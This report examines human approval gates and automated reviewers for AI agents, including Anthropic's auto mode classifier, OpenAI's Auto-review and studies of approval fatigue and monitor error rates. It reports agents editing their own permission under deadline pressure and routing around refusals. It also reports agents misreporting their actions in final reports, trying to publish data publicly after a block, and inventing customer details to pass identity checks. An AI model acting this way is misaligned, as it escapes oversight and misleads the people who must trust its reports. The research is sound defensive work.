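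But a plan can't include details that nobody knows yet. When the manager approves "open the report, then send it to the auditor", the agent hasn't opened the file, so neither of them knows about the second sheet. Her approval of the plan should therefore cover the purpose and order of the steps, and she should still have to approve the email with its exact recipient and attachment. She also needs to approve any step that departs from the plan. Wang and colleagues report that users of Devin, a programming agent, similarly review its plan first and the finished code changes later.

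When an agent operates a computer through its screen, OpenAI's toolkit can group several actions, such as moving the pointer and clicking, under one approval. Asking about the pointer movement alone would be pointless, since any damage would come from the click. OpenAI tells developers who build the approval screen to handle the full list of actions, because a reviewer who sees only the first would unknowingly approve the rest.

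### Time limits and missing reviewers

An agent can sometimes keep working while it waits. In *Agent-First Tool API*, it receives a reference number and an estimated waiting time, and can do other tasks until the software notifies it of the decision. These tasks mustn't change what is under review. If the agent edits the report while the manager is reading the request, her approval no longer matches the file.

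Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* uses expense claims to show how a long wait can work. The program waits up to seven days for an answer. A reminder goes out after four hours, and after 24 hours the request goes to a manager.

A gate that fails closed blocks the action when nobody responds, but a small programming mistake can let the action through. Cloudflare's sample for time limits checks whether an approval arrived and stops with an error if none did. The basic sample has no such check and processes the expense as soon as the wait ends. If the wait simply ends when no approval arrives, as the time-limit sample assumes, code copied from the basic sample alone would pay every claim that nobody answered. Developers should therefore test what happens when the reviewer never responds.

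Waiting can also fail for technical reasons. AWS's service for running agents regularly checks the program's status. AWS warns that if waiting for a reviewer keeps the program from answering these checks, the service ends the session after 15 minutes. The wait has to run separately from the part of the program that answers them.

A second reviewer can shorten the wait or lengthen it. Suppose each of two people answers within an hour 80% of the time, independently of the other. If either may decide, the agent gets an answer within the hour 96% of the time. If both must approve, that falls to 64%. A backup therefore suits urgent requests, while joint approval suits actions for which the company would rather wait than rely on one person's judgement. The backup must have the same authority as the first reviewer, so the request about the bank details can't simply go to whoever is online. (How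 many requests reviewers have time to answer is a matter of where the thresholds lie.)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a cancellation window as a faster alternative for actions of moderate risk. The user gets a notification and has, for example, 30 seconds to cancel before the action becomes final. A cancellation window is a poor safeguard for an email with bank details, because the email is sent if the user is in a meeting and misses the notification.

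#### When waiting causes harm

Pausing for approval isn't always safe. Suppose an agent monitoring a company's servers at 3 a.m. detects what looks like someone copying the customer database and proposes disconnecting the server. There is a 20% chance that the attack is real, in which case an hour's delay would cost €20,000. If the alarm is false, disconnecting the server would cost €500 in lost sales. Waiting an hour for approval would therefore cost €4,000 on average, compared with €400 for disconnecting the server immediately.

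The company can authorise the agent in advance to disconnect the server immediately and then wake someone up. The permission should cover only disconnecting the server, which is reversible. Erasing the server's disk would destroy customer data and evidence of the attack. Disconnecting the server has already stopped the copying, so the agent can wait for approval before it erases anything.

People should also define in advance what counts as an emergency, and a source other than the agent, such as a separate alarm system, should confirm that one is happening. The agent's claim that a task is urgent isn't enough, since a deadline prompted Vuppala's test agent to try to change the permission itself.

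## Do people catch the dangerous actions they are shown?

An approval gate prevents harm only if the reviewer rejects the harmful action. The finance manager may see "2,000 account numbers" in the request and still click "approve" because she has approved forty harmless requests that morning. In a test Anthropic published in August 2026, people rejected only about one in seven of the dangerous commands they saw in permission prompts.

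### Anthropic's experiment

The results come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that new sessions on most plans would send the agent's actions to a classifier instead of asking the user about each one.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts as they coded. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

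The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers rejected only six that it allowed. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
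| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The sample is large enough that chance can't explain the testers' low catch rate, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 11.5% to 15.7%.

The testers and the classifier also tended to miss the same commands. If their mistakes were unrelated, the testers should have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they caught six. Adding the testers as a second check behind the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

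The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a reviewer sees more requests, may explain the drop, but differences between the two groups could too.

Fatigue probably explains at least part of the fall, though a different mix of testers in the two groups could also have contributed. Suppose careful testers catch 25% of dangerous commands, hasty ones catch 3%, and nobody gets tired. If 64% of the early group and 9% of the late group were careful, their catch rates would be 17% and 5%. Hasty testers might well get through more prompts, which would make them more common in the late group, but a split that uneven seems unlikely. The announcement doesn't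 give the size of either group or explain how the moment of the swap was chosen.

### Reasons for caution

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the work agents do, and an agent that doesn't stop for approval can work for longer. The company published the experiment in a product announcement, without the list of commands or the data. No independent team seems to have repeated it. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constantly asking people for approval doesn't lead to safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on hostile instructions, which come from a separate test.

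The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad command. A developer whose only copy of a database is at risk may read more carefully. In other ways, the test could have been easier than real work. People who know they are being evaluated often take more care, and a dangerous command swapped into an unrelated task may stand out. In the GPT-5.6 incidents, by contrast, a deletion came at the end of an ordinary cleanup.

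The announcement also gives no false positive rates for the testers or the classifier. Those rates matter because a tester could catch every dangerous command by rejecting every prompt, but that would block all the safe commands too.

### The 97% approval rate

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic sees this as a sign that many of them approve by reflex, but the rate alone doesn't prove it, because most prompts are probably harmless.

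Suppose 1,000 prompts include 10 dangerous actions and 20 harmless ones that the user doesn't want. An attentive user rejects exactly those 30, while an inattentive user who rejects 30 prompts at random catches, on average, 0.3 of the 10 dangerous actions. Both users approve 97% of the prompts. To tell them apart, someone has to know which prompts were dangerous, as the researchers did in the experiment.

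Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that people may repeatedly approve requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and not necessarily because they trust the agent more. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. Experiences like this could also discourage people from refusing.

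Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Most of these rules were broad, with 5% of users allowing every shell command and another 43% allowing anything run through an interpreter such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that users still receive.

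Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests, so they don't approve everything out of habit. A plan describes the work in terms users understand and raises a question they care about, which is whether the agent is about to do the right job. A request to run one command often does neither.

However, the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous plans, because a developer may reject a safe plan when she prefers a different design. Nobody has planted dangerous plans to see how many users notice. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that planning with the agent was one of the main ways the developers oversaw it. The developers also set limits in advance, watched the agent work and reviewed the result.

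Careful review of a plan is also less useful if the agent departs from it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared plans with logs in 2,646 sessions of programming agents. The agents abandoned about a quarter of the steps they had announced, and their final reports mentioned only about one in eleven of the actions they had taken. A manager who approves a good plan and later reads a reassuring report may therefore never learn of a dangerous action the agent took.

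### Rare dangers are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a laboratory experiment published in 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did. Later work by Wolfe's group found that people see rare targets just as clearly but need more evidence before they answer "yes".

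Some of these misses happen because people press the wrong button. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that most of the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer, although Wolfe's group later showed that it persists in harder searches. This suggests that giving reviewers a few seconds to cancel after clicking "approve" would catch some mistakes, but only those they notice at once.

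Reading a command is a different task from searching an image. Still, two smaller experiments on agent approvals, in which harmful actions were common, found much higher catch rates than Anthropic did:

| | Anthropic | Yan | *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 1,053 paid testers | 34 people outside the software industry | 20 unpaid volunteers |
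| Harmful actions | 1 per session | 7 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| Harmful actions stopped | 13.6% | 59.6% | 45.0% |

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had participants supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, errands and a trip to the airport. Eleven of the assistant's actions were necessary for the user's requests, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The table gives the result for participants who had to approve every action.

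Some approvals in Yan's study were not lapses of attention. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which went beyond the request but which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, participants stopped 68% of the actions that went beyond the request.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, volunteers judged actions involving email, documents and purchasing. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. The volunteers in the table saw only an ordinary prompt with a short description.

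The three experiments differ in their participants, tasks and kinds of harm, so they can't isolate the rarity of harmful actions as the cause. But Anthropic's test was closest to everyday use in how rarely harmful actions appeared, since someone who approves an agent's commands all week may see no dangerous ones.

This creates a problem when agents improve. Suppose an agent's share of harmful actions falls from 2% to 1%, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 50% to 14% because she now sees fewer harmful actions. Although the agent's rate of harmful actions has halved, the share of all actions that are harmful and get past her falls by only 14%, from 1% to 0.86%.

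### Browser warnings, drug alerts and automation bias

Habituation means responding less to something after seeing it many times. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research in which people accepted consent dialogs with little thought when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate.

Browser warnings are a common comparison, but reported click-through rates differ. Wang and colleagues write that users click through more than 90% of warnings about a website's security certificate without reading them. Akhawe and Felt, who analysed over 25 million browser warnings in 2013, found that Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of certificate warnings and Firefox users 33.0%. For warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, the rate was below 25% in both browsers. People evidently don't ignore all warnings, and the gap between the browsers suggests that a warning's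 design affects whether people heed it.

Doctors who prescribe drugs on a computer receive alerts about allergies, doses and harmful combinations. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. Many overrides were justified because the alert didn't matter for that patient, so an override rate is as ambiguous as the 97% approval rate in Claude Code. But doctors who see many irrelevant alerts learn to expect that the next one will be irrelevant.

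Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system even when it is wrong. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer that normally alerted them to problems. According to the essay *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), when the computer failed to raise an alert, people who had its help missed 41% of the problems, compared with 3% for people without it.

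Approval requests can encourage the same reliance. If the guard labels the email to the auditor "low risk", the manager may not open the attachment. Even without a label, she may assume software has already filtered out anything serious. It may be better to show her the facts behind the guard's assessment without the label.

Reviewers may also become less critical over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. As reviewers gained experience, they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell.

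These reviewers may have had good reason to become more lenient, because the agents received updates during the seven-month study. Yu and colleagues didn't directly measure the code's quality, so they couldn't rule this out. They also studied finished code, which a reviewer can inspect for hours, while a permission prompt holds up work until someone answers it.

### Attentive reviewers who still miss errors

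A reviewer can pay attention and still approve a harmful action because she doesn't understand it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files (some reports involved both). For example, a user who carefully reads a request to run "setup.py" still can't tell from it what the file does.

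*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar problem among 36 people overseeing a programming agent. They ran tests and inspected the output, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. The number of defects they found varied considerably between tasks, while their confidence hardly changed. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether she has checked enough.

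Clearer displays can increase false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies in which people missed errors in records of an agent's steps. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. This may be because the display marked requirements with green ticks, including some the agent hadn't met.

People also disagree about what counts as dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled the risk of 125 agent actions, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is mostly not a problem for clearly dangerous commands like the one in Anthropic's test. But for borderline actions such as the email to the auditor, a decision that looks like a mistake to one reviewer may be another's considered judgement.

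### Remedies tested on agent approvals

#### More informative requests

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* compared four ways of presenting the same actions, with 20 volunteers for each:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions stopped | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
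| The details, the user's restriction and a full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequences | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Organising it around the consequences may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Neither version worked especially well when the violation depended on several earlier steps, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 such actions with each.

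The best version took twice as long as the short description. The extra 17 seconds per request add up to almost half an hour over 100 requests. A reviewer is unlikely to spend that time if nearly all the requests are harmless. The volunteers made only 12 decisions each, so the study can't show whether they would keep reading after 50.

#### Fewer requests

If reviewers pay less attention with each request, a guard that sends them fewer requests may catch more dangerous actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* argues that safety is greatest when the guard sends only some actions to a person. Anthropic's figures can illustrate this, if we assume that fatigue caused the fall from 17% to 5%.

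Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day, four of them dangerous. If the guard asks the reviewer about all 200 and she catches 5% of the dangerous ones, she stops 0.2 on average. If it asks about only 40, including three of the dangerous ones, and she catches 17% of those, she stops 0.5, even though the fourth runs without review. Asking about fewer actions helps only if the guard is good at choosing which ones to send her. If the 40 included just one dangerous action, she would stop 0.17, slightly fewer than when the guard asked about everything.

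Yan tested two ways of reducing the number of approval requests, and neither raised the catch rate. In one group, a language model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants stopped 53.9% of these seven, compared with 59.6% in the group that reviewed all 18 actions. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it shows no sign of the improvement one might expect when seven of the ten requests should be refused.

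Another group wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They received about 11 requests each but stopped only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as requests. They approved 67% of the unwanted actions they saw, perhaps because having written rules made them feel protected. Those who objected most strongly to a type of action could also have chosen "never" for it, leaving more permissive people to answer the requests.

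Eighteen actions are too few to cause much fatigue, so Yan's results don't rule out that reducing the number of approval requests would help over a full working day. They do suggest that doing so isn't enough if people don't recognise which actions exceed what they asked for.

### Remedies not yet tested on agent approvals

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They list many remedies from research on automation and recommend combining several of them. But this is a position paper, and it doesn't test any of the remedies on people who approve agents' actions.

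#### Planted test cases

A company can insert fake dangerous requests among the real ones and record how many a reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing the fake requests could lead to a break, a change of reviewer or more training. Anthropic used this technique in its experiment to measure attention, but didn't test whether inserting fake requests regularly improves it.

Planting dangerous requests as tests may help reviewers catch real ones. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the company adds another 20, the reviewer sees 21 times as many dangerous requests. In a 2007 study of visual search, Wolfe's group found that short practice periods with frequent targets and feedback helped people keep finding targets when these became rare again. For agents, the software must also prevent planted actions from running, even if the reviewer approves them.

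Planted cases would also give designers the catch rate they need to set the review band, although a single reviewer's score is imprecise. A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 planted actions could plausibly have a true catch rate of anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a company could misuse the scores to judge employees' performance. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted actions.

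#### Stating reasons before approving

Mitchell and colleagues propose asking the reviewer a question, such as what assumption her decision rests on, before a high-stakes approval. For the email to the auditor, the question could be "Why does the auditor need the account numbers?" If the manager can't answer, she has found the problem herself. In a related method, she records her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which makes her harder to sway.

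The evidence comes from people who made decisions with AI advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that making people think before accepting the advice reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. If every shell command required a written reason, users would probably type "ok" or turn the prompts off, so this remedy suits only a few important actions.

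#### Two reviewers

If two people each independently catch 13.6% of dangerous actions, and either can block an action, together they catch about 25% (1 − 0.864²). If each catches 50%, together they catch 75%. Both combined figures are probably too optimistic, because two people who see the same uninformative prompt will tend to make the same mistake. In Anthropic's experiment, even the testers and the classifier missed many of the same commands, though they work very differently.

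Each reviewer may also rely on the other. When Skitka and colleagues repeated their flight simulation with crews of two in 2000, the crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the computer hadn't flagged. A second reviewer should therefore decide without seeing the first reviewer's decision, and preferably know something the first doesn't, as the data protection officer would for the auditor's file.

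#### Rotation and breaks

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and moving people between tasks. Yu and colleagues suggest limiting how much agent-written code one person reviews, and rechecking long runs of approvals. These measures target fatigue, so they can at best restore the attention a reviewer had at the start. In Anthropic's experiment, that would have meant catching about 17% of dangerous commands.

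Rotation is also hard to arrange when the reviewer is the user. A programmer working alone with an agent has no colleague to take over after 50 prompts, and she wants the task finished. Mitchell and colleagues would give oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the agent's work. A company could do this for payments or changes to a live database, but that reviewer would know less about what the user intended.

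## Can an automated reviewer take the person's place?

In auto mode, Claude Code sends an agent's riskier actions to a classifier instead of asking the user about them. In Anthropic's experiment, this classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people caught 13.6%. It is good at recognising danger, but worse at judging whether the user has agreed to a dangerous action.

Auto mode began as an option, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, it is now the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirms this as of 12 November 2026. Scripted runs still start in manual mode, where Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance. Sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health data also start in manual mode.

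### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes these steps:

1. Claude Code checks the action against the user's own rules and a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. Tools on the list run at once.
2. File edits inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
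3. Everything else goes to a fast filter, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The filter answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to err towards blocking.
4. If the filter flags the action, the classifier examines it again and reasons step by step before deciding.

Auto mode suspends broad user rules such as "allow every Python command", because these rules would let the most damaging commands skip the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one for running a project's tests, still apply.

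The classifier has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as sending internal data outside the company or switching off logging. It checks each action against these rules, then against a list of exceptions, and finally against what the user asked for. It treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

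### What the reviewer can and can't read

Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and tool results. An agent trying to finish a task might write that the user "implicitly approved" a deletion, and a classifier that read this might allow the deletion. Tool results can contain hostile instructions from files and web pages, which could mislead the classifier as well as the agent.

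Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it received the explanations and results too, it did worse on a set of actions that went beyond what users wanted. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked some actions that users had plainly requested.

One drawback of this design is that the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. If an agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the agent may have looked it up or made it up. *ToolFence* (2026) offers a possible remedy. Its reviewer receives labels showing whether each argument's value came from the user, a particular tool or the model.

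In the auditor example, the classifier would receive the manager's instruction, the auditor's address and the name of the file, but not the contents of the second sheet, so it would probably approve the email. A developer can partly fix this, because Claude Code now lets a company's own software attach a note for the classifier to a tool's result. For example, the software could note that the file contains 2,000 bank account numbers.

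Scripts cause a similar problem. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has the script's text from the earlier tool call, but if the script was already in the project, the classifier may have only the command that runs it.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a file nobody mentioned. Without a reviewer, 71.6% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% under auto mode. Their reviewer, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated environment and bases its decision on what the command changed. When Caper replaced the built-in classifier in Claude Code, 6.9% of the tasks ended in harm. It wrongly blocked the command in 2.0% of 102 matching tasks with a harmless tool.

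The 62.7% isn't auto mode's usual failure rate, because these tasks target a known weakness and Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the classifier. In a more varied set of 682 programming tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper. A trial run works only for actions that a computer can undo. Caper blocks network access during the trial, so it could record an attempt to contact the mail server, but it couldn't send the auditor's email and then undo it.

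### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic published auto mode's error rates in March 2026. It measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. Those 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
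| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and reasoning check | 0.4% | 17% |

The reasoning check examines only what the filter has flagged, so it can correct a false alarm but can't catch an action that the filter let through. If it wrongly clears a harmful action that the filter flagged, it adds to the misses.

Suppose 10,000 actions go through this process and 10 of them are harmful. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, auto mode would wrongly block about 40 harmless actions. It would also catch 8 of the 10 harmful ones, so about five out of six blocks would be mistakes. The filter alone would catch 9 of the harmful actions, but it would wrongly block about 850 harmless ones.

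The reasoning check therefore avoids about 810 needless blocks but adds one miss. If a miss costs €10,000, this is worthwhile only if a needless block costs more than about €13. A block that only makes the agent try again may cost less. But twenty blocks in one session trigger human review, and false alarms would reach that number after about 235 actions on average with the filter alone, compared with about 5,000 with both checks.

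An action with a 0.1% chance of causing a €10,000 loss costs an average of €10 without review and €10.64 with a person who catches 13.6% of harmful actions. With an automated reviewer that has the March error rates, the average would be about €1.92, if each check costs €0.02 and each needless block costs €50.

The 17% is only about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overstepping that nobody noticed, which may be harder to detect. Since March, Anthropic has moved the classifier from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so the current rate may be different.

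The miss rate can be far higher on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for managing software systems. Auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions, according to *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, Machine Heart's article about the study. Many of these actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. Everyday requests are usually clearer, so the 81% doesn't measure how often auto mode fails in normal use.

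### Recognising danger but misjudging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly counted it as approved by the user. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent overwrites the version history on the server. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as approval for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording that did more good than harm.

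*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) similarly describes such risks as a matter of authorisation, not capability. An agent can complete its task and still do damage by taking a sensible-looking step that the user never approved.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether guards can tell an authorised operation from the same operation without authorisation, using 40 scenarios with four versions each. A plain review by a language model gave a correct and usable answer for all four versions in 22 scenarios, and the best of the four designs did so in 34. How a developer presents the question to a model therefore seems to matter a great deal, although researchers wrote these scenarios for the test.

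Auto mode's current rules set a strict standard for consent. According to Anthropic, a user who wants to lift the block on overwriting a branch's history must name the branch, so "you can force-push" isn't enough. An approval normally covers one action. The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks for them.

Users can forbid actions in conversation too. If a user says "wait until I review before deploying", the agent can't lift that condition by deciding that the review has taken place. However, the classifier rereads the conversation each time it checks an action, so the restriction is lost if Claude Code has shortened a long conversation and dropped that message. A written rule that denies the action doesn't have this problem.

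### What happens after a denial

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than work around the block. In one case at Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

A false alarm therefore usually leads to one more attempt rather than ending the task. In most sessions, however, the reason is now just the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", which gives the agent less information than a written explanation of what was wrong with its action.

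After three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval again. False alarms tend to cluster, because repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. If false alarms were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, the chance of three in a row would be about one in 16 million.

An unattended run may have nobody to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. Claude Code now blocks the action and lets the agent continue. A cluster of false alarms therefore no longer ends the run, but an agent that keeps proposing forbidden actions can also continue without anyone checking it.

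In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But the number doesn't show how many denials were correct. With a false positive rate of 0.4% and 26 reviewed actions per session, false alarms alone would produce a denial in about 10% of sessions.

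### Do agents recover from a block?

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that agents rarely completed their tasks properly after a block. The study tested two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, such as changing a booking or an order for a simulated customer.

In one set-up, the agent worked without a reviewer. In the other two, the model running the agent also checked each proposed action and could send it back with criticism. After three rejections in one turn, the software accepted the last proposal anyway. Each of the two models attempted every task three times in each set-up, for a total of 2,970 runs.

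The reviewer caught as many as 94% of the forbidden actions, but the agents never completed more than 5.3% of tasks without breaking a rule. Runs with at least one intervention succeeded only 6% to 26% of the time, even counting successes that broke a rule. The review also increased token use by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8, which is the "tax" in the title.

These results are weaker evidence about recovery than they seem, because the agents were poor at the tasks to begin with. In the two set-ups with a reviewer, agents succeeded in only 21.3% of runs with no rejection or technical error, and in 18.7% of runs with a rejection but no technical error. Part of that 2.6-point difference may exist because harder tasks lead to more rejections. The agents also had trouble with basic facts. GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule against invented details in 93.7% of its retail runs, for example by making up a customer's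 name and postcode to get past an identity check.

Sah and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models may recover differently, and the available evidence suggests they do. In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, the automatic reviewer denied seven requests. The agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in the other three. Seven denials is a very small sample, but the result is consistent with OpenAI's overall recovery rate of more than half.

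The tests by Wu and colleagues suggest that giving the agent a specific reason for a block helps. In one task, a command for updating a database also deleted three tables. Caper blocked it and explained that the database had shrunk and there was no backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update. The agent safely completed 60.8% of the 102 dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with 17.6% without a reviewer.

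### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex has an automated reviewer called Auto-review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a design that differs from auto mode in several ways:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Main actions reviewed | Shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits |
| Agent's explanations | Hidden from the reviewer | The reviewer reads the agent's visible updates, but not its private reasoning |
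| Tool results | Hidden from the reviewer | The reviewer reads the relevant ones |
| Limit on denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| At the limit | Claude Code asks the user, if one is present | Codex interrupts the agent's current turn |

Auto-review reads tool results, which could show that the auditor's file contains bank details. It can also look things up itself, though it rarely does. However, a misleading explanation from the agent could influence it. Anthropic found that hiding this material worked better, but tested that only with its own classifier and set of actions.

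Auto-review also depends more on the sandbox, because it doesn't examine commands that stay inside it, even destructive ones. This leaves it with far fewer decisions to make. Only three of the 720 requests in the snapshot reached a user.

In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of employees' requests to leave the sandbox. It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped, so it missed 9.7%. Anthropic's auto mode missed 17%, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because Anthropic used real cases. The 0.9% of requests that Auto-review denied can't all be counted as false alarms, because OpenAI compared its decisions with those of users, who may have approved some requests they should have refused.

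A user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to Auto-review, which can deny it again if company policy doesn't let the user authorise that kind of action.

### Evidence from real sessions and simulated attacks

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. In May and June 2026, it examined Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data. A language model graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

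These percentages don't show how common serious harm is in either mode, because they cover only flagged sessions. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each involve serious harm that the safety system flags. If the system flags 1,000 manual sessions in total but 2,625 auto mode sessions, the rates among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes are equally safe. The system might flag more auto mode sessions if, for example, it also flags those in which auto mode blocked an action.

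Users could also choose their mode at the time, so those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks or been more careful. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions or say whether people checked the model's grades. However, Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode, so a session may include more actions that could go wrong, which could make auto mode look worse.

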